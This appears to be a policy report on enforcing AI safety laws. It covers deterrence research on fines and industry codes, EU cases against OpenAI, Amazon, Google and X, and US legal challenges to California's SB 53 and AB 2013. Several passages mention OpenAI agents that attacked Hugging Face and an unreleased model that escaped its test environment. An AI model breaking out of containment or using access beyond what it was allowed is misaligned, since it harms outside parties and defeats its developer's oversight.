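Researchers have also not settled whether an authority should focus on catching more offenders or punishing them harder. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, earlier field research had estimated the effect of each but never formally compared the two.

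### A fine that backfired

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child (then about $2.70) for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and the researchers kept counting until week 20.

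| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After its removal (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine was roughly the price of half an hour of babysitting. Its small size does not explain why lateness rose, because being late had previously been free. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and had held back in case it was something serious, such as losing their child's place. On this account, once the centres announced the fine, parents concluded that it was the worst they could expect, and they still believed this after the fine ended.

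This finding conflicts less with the paper mill study than it seems to, because in both studies people learned from a fine how strict the authority behind it was. The mills learned that the regulator was tougher than they had expected, while the parents learned that the day-care centre was more lenient than they had expected.

A first penalty under SB 53 could deter further violations or encourage them. A developer that paid $1 million for breaking a commitment might conclude that it could afford to break others, because that is the Act's maximum penalty for a single violation. California's other legal claims reduce that danger, because a broken promise might also lead to an injunction, the loss of profits or several years of litigation.

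Gneezy and Rustichini did not claim that every fine has this effect, and thought that a very large one would probably have stopped parents from being late. Their experiment covered a mild offence at ten small day-care centres in one city. In a later online survey by other researchers, people presented with a similar situation said that a fine would make them less likely to be late, but only while it was in place. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but the disagreement is a good reason not to base a theory of corporate penalties on the day-care study. The parents were also deciding for themselves, often in a hurry, whereas a company deciding whether to delay a model has lawyers, accountants and a board.

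### Europe's fines on technology companies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Authorities had imposed about €7.1 billion in fines under it by January 2026, according to an annual survey by the law firm DLA Piper. That total is based on announced fines, and companies can end up paying much less.

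About a tenth of it came from one decision. In July 2021, Luxembourg's data-protection authority fined Amazon €746 million over targeted advertising, after a French digital-rights group complained in May 2018. In March 2026, almost eight years after the complaint, the country's Administrative Court annulled the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) explains that the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality before setting the penalty. The court invited the authority to reconsider the case.

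The European Commission will face the same two issues when it fines a developer under the AI Act. Its decision could fail for the same reason if it describes an unsafe test in detail but barely covers what the developer's managers knew.

| Case | Start | Fine | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italian data-protection authority | March 2023 | €15 million, November 2024 | Annulled, March 2026 |
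| Amazon, Luxembourg data-protection authority | May 2018 | €746 million, July 2021 | Annulled, March 2026 |
| Google, European Commission (competition law) | April 2015 | €4.34 billion, July 2018 | Cut to €4.125 billion in 2022; upheld, July 2026 |

The Commission has a better record than the national authorities in these three cases, though three cases are weak evidence. Courts cut its fine on Google for restricting makers of Android phones by only about 5 per cent. But the case took more than 11 years from the opening of the investigation to the final judgment.

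In June 2026, the EU's General Court partly annulled the European Commission's decision to designate Meta as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, a law on competition between large platforms. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reported that the Commission had not adequately assessed changes that Meta made to its Marketplace service in July 2023. AI developers change their products much more often, so officials may have to defend their findings about a model after the developer has replaced it more than once.

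The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is probably the nearest precedent for the AI Act, because it is also fairly new and the Commission enforces it directly. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under that law against the social network X in December 2023, and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were verified, that its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that the company obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

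Outsiders could see much of the evidence for those breaches by using the site. The Commission had also opened an inquiry into how X dealt with illegal content and manipulation, which requires more judgement, and had not finished it when it imposed the fine. If enforcement of the AI Act followed a similar pattern, penalties for missing training summaries or misleading answers would come early, while deciding whether a developer's test environment was safe enough would take much longer.

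If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI in January 2027 and took as long as it did with X, it would issue a fine around the start of 2029, before any appeal.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, is the only one in Europe to have issued a final penalty over the launch of a generative AI product, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. It fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December.

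The case began on 20 March 2023, when a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante opened an inquiry on its own initiative after reading press reports, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days after the fault, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April, after OpenAI offered to cooperate.

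The Garante imposed the fine 19 months after the fault. It found that OpenAI had not reported the breach to the regulator, had not identified a legal basis for training on personal data, had told people too little about how it used their data and had no system for checking users' ages. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026), it argued, among other things, that the fine greatly exceeded its Italian revenue at the time.

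In March 2025 a Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the regulator's entire decision. According to Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy*, the court found that the wrong authority had issued the fine, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Under the GDPR, a company with its main or only European base in one member state deals mainly with that state's authority on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. The Garante formally opened its penalty case on 26 January 2024, 20 days before the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary as the company's European base.

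The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland the files on the continuing ones. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, the body that coordinates national authorities (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company establishes a European base before a final decision.

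The Garante had pointed out that the non-binding opinion was about continuing infringements. But according to the opinion, the problem arises "mainly" with such infringements. The judge took that word to mean that it could also arise with completed ones, and decided the €15 million case partly on that basis.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find the reasoning unpersuasive and argue that it leaves a gap in enforcement for the period when ChatGPT was launched. Their concern is that a company could release a product across Europe, wait to see which authority investigates, and then open an office elsewhere before that authority finishes. Nothing in the judgment suggests that OpenAI chose Dublin for that reason, and the company set up its Irish subsidiary in March 2023, well before the penalty case.

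This defence would not work against a fine on the provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act, because the Commission enforces those rules wherever the provider has its office. But a similar delay could happen in any enforcement system. If the Garante had issued its fine before February 2024, the court would not have had this reason to annul it.

The temporary ban achieved much more than the fine. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people object to their data being used for training and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. Ireland's authority got similar results without fining anyone. In June 2024, Meta agreed to pause its plans to train models on European users' public posts, and it resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024, the Irish authority went to court to stop X from training its chatbot,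 Grok, on such posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

These cases seem to conflict with the paper-mill study, in which non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. The difference is probably that a ban would deprive OpenAI of a national market for as long as it resisted, whereas a mill that received a formal notice could keep producing paper. The mill study also helps explain why other companies learn less from an informal settlement. They can see what OpenAI changed, but there is no court or regulatory decision still in force that sets out what the law required.

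### A code with no penalties

The best-known study of an industry code without sanctions concerns Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry adopted in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster. Members of the main trade association had to commit to principles and management practices on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. The association did not send outside inspectors to check compliance or expel companies that fell short.

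In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies. They used data on more than 3,000 facilities from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories report their releases of listed chemicals. They adjusted for factory size and type of production, and weighted chemicals by toxicity.

After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. Companies that joined also tended to pollute more for their size and sector than those that did not, which suggests that some joined more for the programme's reputation than for its discipline. King and Lenox concluded that such codes are difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions.

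The study can't show that Responsible Care made any particular company worse, because companies chose whether to join. A firm with a serious pollution problem might have joined because it expected progress to be slow. The programme may also have helped with things the register did not record, such as preparing for accidents. The trade association later required members to be certified by outside auditors, so the findings cover only the early version.

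The parallel with AI is closest for commitments such as the White House accord of September 2026, which lets a company take credit on the day it signs. The parallel is weaker for SB 53 frameworks, which carry penalties, unless their promises are too loose to enforce.

### Scoring AI companies on their promises

King and Lenox had a public register of pollution from factories. Researchers who study AI developers have no equivalent, so they mostly score what companies say about themselves.

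In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had signed up to eight commitments from 2023, including outside testing, protection of model weights and labelling of AI-generated content. They turned each commitment into a detailed list of criteria and gave points only for conduct a company had publicly disclosed.

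The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best, with 83 per cent. The companies were weakest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero here could mean either that the company has poor security or that it has good security it does not describe in public, perhaps because a description would help thieves. High scores can also be misread. OpenAI scored highest for disclosure the year before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack does not make the score wrong, because the score did not measure containment, but a customer or legislator who read 83 per cent as a safety rating would have been badly misled.

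*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what 12 companies promised in their frameworks, rather than how they performed. Its 65 criteria were drawn from risk management in older industries and included whether a company states how much risk it will accept. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

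That last figure is useful to a regulator because it means a company could improve its framework considerably by adding clauses that at least one competitor already considered acceptable. But the study doesn't score whether companies keep their promises, so a company could raise its score by adding commitments that it later ignored. To find out whether developers follow their frameworks, someone would have to combine the two approaches and check internal records against each clause.

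### The conditions on which the findings agree

Fines worked on the paper mills when violations were easy to see. The mills reported figures every month, and inspectors visited each mill about once a year on average to check them. Employees who falsified the figures risked prison. SB 53 has no comparable checks, so the same fine might not work in California.

Detecting violations was not enough to prevent them. The day-care centres knew which parents were late, and lateness still doubled. A public register listed the chemical companies' emissions, but the early version of Responsible Care did not expel companies for poor records.

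The evidence on speed is less direct, because none of these studies compared quick penalties with slow ones. Mills were fined an average of more than five months after a violation, which is fast by the standards of technology cases. The effect of a fine faded by more than half in the second year, so an authority that brings one famous case and then stops should expect its influence to decline. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of a ban imposed after ten days, but the fine imposed after 19 months, which the company never had to pay, led to no documented change.

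Outside verification is the condition AI developers are furthest from meeting, but California could start with a small team of inspectors. Large frontier developers are few enough for the team to visit each one every year, choose a handful of commitments with set dates from the developer's framework and ask to see the records.

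## Legal challenges that could block or delay enforcement

A developer facing a penalty can dispute the facts of its case or challenge the law itself. Challenges to the law are the bigger threat to enforcement, because one success could protect every developer. In the United States, the main arguments are that federal law overrides state law and that forcing a company to publish safety information violates its right to free speech. In the EU, the main dispute is whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

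### The executive order against state AI laws

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the US Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Justice Department memo that created the task force, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), lists possible grounds for challenging a state law: it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations preempt it, or it is otherwise unlawful.

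The order does not cancel any state law. The US Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law, but an executive order is an instruction to federal officials. A federal agency's regulation can also override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the necessary power. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the federal laws on airline deregulation and car emissions, in which Congress restricted what states could do. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who has spoken favourably of the White House's plans, described Congress as "where preemption authority ultimately lies", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

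The task force therefore has to persuade a judge, and it could argue that SB 53 conflicts with federal law even though no federal statute expressly overrides it. The FTC proposed a theory of this kind on 1 July 2026, when it asked for comments on a draft policy statement that treated state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with a system of federal regulation. But no federal statute sets safety rules for frontier models, so SB 53 has little to conflict with. Its ban on misleading statements is also similar to the FTC's own rule against deception. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

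The interstate commerce argument is stronger. SB 53 has no territorial limit, so a developer in Texas could argue that California is regulating work done entirely outside the state. However, in 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raised nearly all of the pigs elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act is less exposed to this argument because it requires a link to the state.

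The Justice Department first tested its powers against a Colorado law that would have made developers guard against discrimination by their systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the department joined the case two weeks later. According to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*, the department argued that the law denied people equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination that promotes diversity. It did not rely on preemption. The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination.

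Colorado's experience should still worry California, because it shows that a lawsuit can weaken a law before a court rules. Colorado agreed not to enforce its AI Act against xAI until the court ruled on an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 14 May, before any ruling, the governor signed a replacement that EPIC said removed important safety and testing requirements. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year's federal moves, dated 29 November, mentions no Justice Department suit against either SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

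### What a federal law would have to say

Congress could override the state laws but has repeatedly declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach a ban to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. It would have replaced the frontier safety laws with federal duties, including audits every six months. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A developer that ignored its framework for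 90 days could have owed $90 million, whereas under SB 53 it might owe only $1 million. Preemption would not necessarily have weakened penalties, although the federal duties would also have expired after three years.

On 23 July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Under section 9(b), states could not place "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of risks, outside audits and the reporting of incidents. Those subjects include most of SB 53, but the wording leaves several questions:

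- "New" could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, or only duties that a state creates after the bill becomes law. SB 53 would probably survive the second reading.
- The bill preserves laws that apply to businesses generally. California could therefore keep suing under its Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and nuisance law, as it has against OpenAI, but a developer might object if the state used the UCL to enforce SB 53 indirectly.
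- Congress would need to say whether a state can still penalise breaches that happened before the federal law took effect.

Trahan's outline of 19 November proposes a major change, "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text. Someone would have to decide which law is more protective, and that may not be obvious. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, for example, while a federal law might require audits that SB 53 does not.

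Full preemption looks unlikely in the next Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But they lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, so a federal law setting minimum standards would probably need Trump's agreement or substantial Republican support. The state laws remain in force until Congress acts.

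### xAI's free-speech case

Even without federal action, a company could challenge SB 53 under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to ban it. The leading AI case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

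xAI sued on 29 December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its chances depend largely on how strictly the courts review the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three levels:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
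- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without demanding more than necessary.
- **Zauderer review**, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient. It covers factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures, and most laws pass.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, as an injunction requires. He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the most lenient test, and wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

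On appeal, xAI argued that California had relied only on "consumer curiosity", an interest too weak to justify the law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the case on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position, but that Judge Danielle Forrest also asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, the court had not ruled and the law remained in force. The appeal will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, so even if California wins, the trial court will still have to decide the constitutional claims.

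### How far the argument reaches SB 53

Even if California wins the case over AB 2013, courts could still block SB 53. AB 2013 mainly requires companies to disclose facts about data they have already used, whereas SB 53 also requires judgments about disasters that may never happen. That difference became more important on 9 November, when the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws.

The Ninth Circuit voted two to one to let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It found that a second law, which required reports on climate-related financial risk, probably violated the First Amendment. Those reports called for predictive and subjective judgments about risk, strategy and future operations, and the court treated them as non-commercial speech. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure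 Laws* also reported that the court rejected mandatory reporting of suppliers' and customers' emissions because it found them too remote from a company's own business. Further review is possible, and the dissenting judge would also have blocked the emissions reports that the majority allowed.

A developer could use that ruling against SB 53's transparency reports, which must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. Assessing whether a model might materially contribute to 50 deaths involves a prediction on which experts disagree. The developer could also cite two earlier Ninth Circuit decisions discussed by Sokhansanj and Arnold. The court blocked a law requiring social media companies to report how they dealt with topics such as hate speech and misinformation, and another requiring online services to assess and mitigate the risk of exposing children to harmful content.

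California would answer that those cases involved political controversy or judgments about other people's speech, whereas SB 53 concerns the safety of a company's own product. A developer can report that it ran a biological-weapons test and what it found without taking a political position. In the social media case, the judges also suggested that a state may require companies to disclose their existing policies. That supports California's position on frameworks that developers had already written, but is less helpful for a company that has to write about all ten topics for the first time.

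Some duties in SB 53 are therefore more vulnerable to legal challenge than others. The assessments below are inferences from the rulings so far, none of which concerned SB 53.

| Duty under SB 53 | California's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic product information | Strong | It consists of facts about a product |
| Publish a safety framework | Uncertain | It describes the company's own practices, but the state dictates the topics |
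| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Weakest | They involve predictions, like the climate-risk reports |
| Report incidents confidentially to the state | Fairly strong | The reports are short, factual and not for publication |
| Follow the framework | Fairly strong | This regulates conduct |
| Make no misleading statements | Strong for statements to customers | The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech |

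If a court struck down the duty to publish a safety framework, it would have to decide whether the duty to follow one could remain in force. California could argue that a company can write and follow a framework without publishing it. But outsiders would then find it much harder to notice a breach.

Even under strict scrutiny, California would have a better case for SB 53 than it had for AB 2013, because preventing mass deaths, unlike satisfying consumer curiosity, is a compelling interest. It would be harder to prove that publication is necessary, since a developer could argue that confidential reports to officials would also reveal the danger. California could reply that customers, employees and researchers may spot failures that a small state office would miss.

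### Trade secrets and late lawsuits

xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. The argument gains some strength from the law's reach back to models released since January 2022, whose developers had no warning of the duty. Judge Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but he found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" instead of showing what was distinctive about its own data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to claim that compliance must destroy valuable secrets.

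This objection is weaker against SB 53. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that developers can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish under that law. A company raising the objection would first have to explain why redaction did not protect its secrets.

Developers that want an emergency injunction may also have waited too long. In July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people. It sued three months after the law passed and asked for emergency relief three days before the law took effect. A judge refused an injunction mainly because of that delay, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A developer that has complied with SB 53 since January 2026 would have trouble calling its situation urgent now. In New York, a suit filed in December would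 come about nine months after the governor signed the amended RAISE Act.

A late developer can still raise its constitutional arguments as a defence when a state seeks a penalty. It may also be able to sue before then. According to PPC Land, the court let xAI sue before any enforcement because California had not ruled out acting against the company.

California's suit against OpenAI avoids much of this risk. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and testing its models unsafely, and neither claim depends on a duty to publish anything.

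### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the AI Act, even if valid, does not apply to the summer's incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. By this argument, an agent that breaks into someone else's servers is still excluded if nobody has supplied it to a customer, even though it has affected outsiders.

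A Commission official gave a broader interpretation in October 2026. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico, which reported the remark, expected it to cause legal disputes.

The official's test makes practical sense, because the public needs protection from an escaped model whether or not it is on sale. But the test depends on a model's effects instead of its supply, which is the basis of the Act's definition. Also, if the rules start to apply only when a model escapes, the developer has no duty under them to secure the test environment beforehand. The Commission could punish what the developer did after the escape, such as reporting it late, but not the carelessness that caused it.

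The Act's exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". That phrase describes a planned trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

The Commission has a better argument if it relies on a model that was already on the market. The Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model. If OpenAI was already supplying GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, Article 55 required it to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, expressly including those from its "development". The Commission could argue that testing a released model without adequate containment breached that duty. OpenAI would answer that the word "development" does not extend the Act to research that Article 2 excludes, and that the unreleased model did the damage. The logs might show how much each model contributed.

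The Commission may be planning a similar argument, judging by what Bloomberg's sources described, but its power to fine began only in August, which it would still have to address.

Developers could also dispute whether the Act covers models used only in-house. Its preamble says that the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A preamble cannot create a duty by itself, though judges use it to interpret the law. A developer whose unreleased model writes code for its commercial products would struggle to argue that this work is not essential. SB 53 avoids the dispute by expressly covering risks from internal use.

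As of early December 2026, no EU court had decided whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during a test. If the Commission opened proceedings, it would have to take a formal position, and a developer could then challenge the final decision.

### Review by the EU courts

Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine without having to send the case back to the Commission for a new amount.

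A developer has two months and ten days from notification to challenge an EU fine in the General Court, which examines both the facts and the law. The loser can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The General Court rarely increases fines. In 2007 it raised a cartel fine on the chemical company BASF, but only by about €54,000. A developer with a plausible argument therefore risks little by going to court, apart from legal costs and interest.

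Competition cases show how long appeals against fines can take. Google challenged the Commission's 2017 fine over its shopping service and lost its final appeal seven years later. Its case over Android phones took eight years from fine to final judgment. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009. The General Court first upheld the fine, but the Court of Justice sent the case back, and the fine's annulment became final only in 2024. If the Commission fined an AI developer in early 2029, a case as long as either of Google's would end in 2036 or 2037.

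An appeal does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision. A company can usually postpone paying a fine by providing a bank guarantee, but an order to change or withdraw a model remains in force unless the court suspends it. To win a suspension, the company would have to show that its case is plausible and that it risks serious, irreparable harm before the final judgment. Judges do not normally treat financial loss alone as irreparable, so the company might have to obey an order for years while contesting it.

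### Staff, money and pressure from Washington

An authority with a sound legal case may still lack the staff to bring it. The AI Office was still recruiting in the summer of 2026, and New York's DIGIT did not name its first full-time hire until that September. Large developers have to pay DIGIT's costs, which partly protects it from budget cuts, but very few companies will share the bill and they may contest the amount.

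California's Justice Department asked for money from the Unfair Competition Law fund to monitor and enforce AB 2013, according to Popular AI. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* noted that the Attorney General is also building AI expertise within the office. Defending against constitutional suits draws on the same resources. xAI alone has sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over AI laws in less than a year. For comparison, the federal draft bill of June 2026 would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years.

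Limited staff will influence which cases an authority chooses. Proving that a document is missing takes little expertise, but proving that a test environment was inadequate takes engineers who can examine the model and withstand cross-examination by the developer's experts. States can share some of this work, as the 15 that demanded OpenAI's records have begun to do. They may have more allies after the November elections, because Democrats gained attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio.

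The Commission also has to consider how the US government might respond. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions. In December 2025, after the Commission fined X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

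Pressure from the American government is not a legal defence, and an EU court would not cancel a fine because of it. It could have more influence earlier, when the Commission decides whether to open proceedings and whether to accept commitments instead of imposing a fine. Developers and their critics would rarely be able to prove that politics had affected such a decision.

The Commission can best answer the charge that it targets American companies by noting that the FTC is investigating the same companies and that California has sued OpenAI. It can also point out that in August it requested training-data summaries from more than 30 companies.
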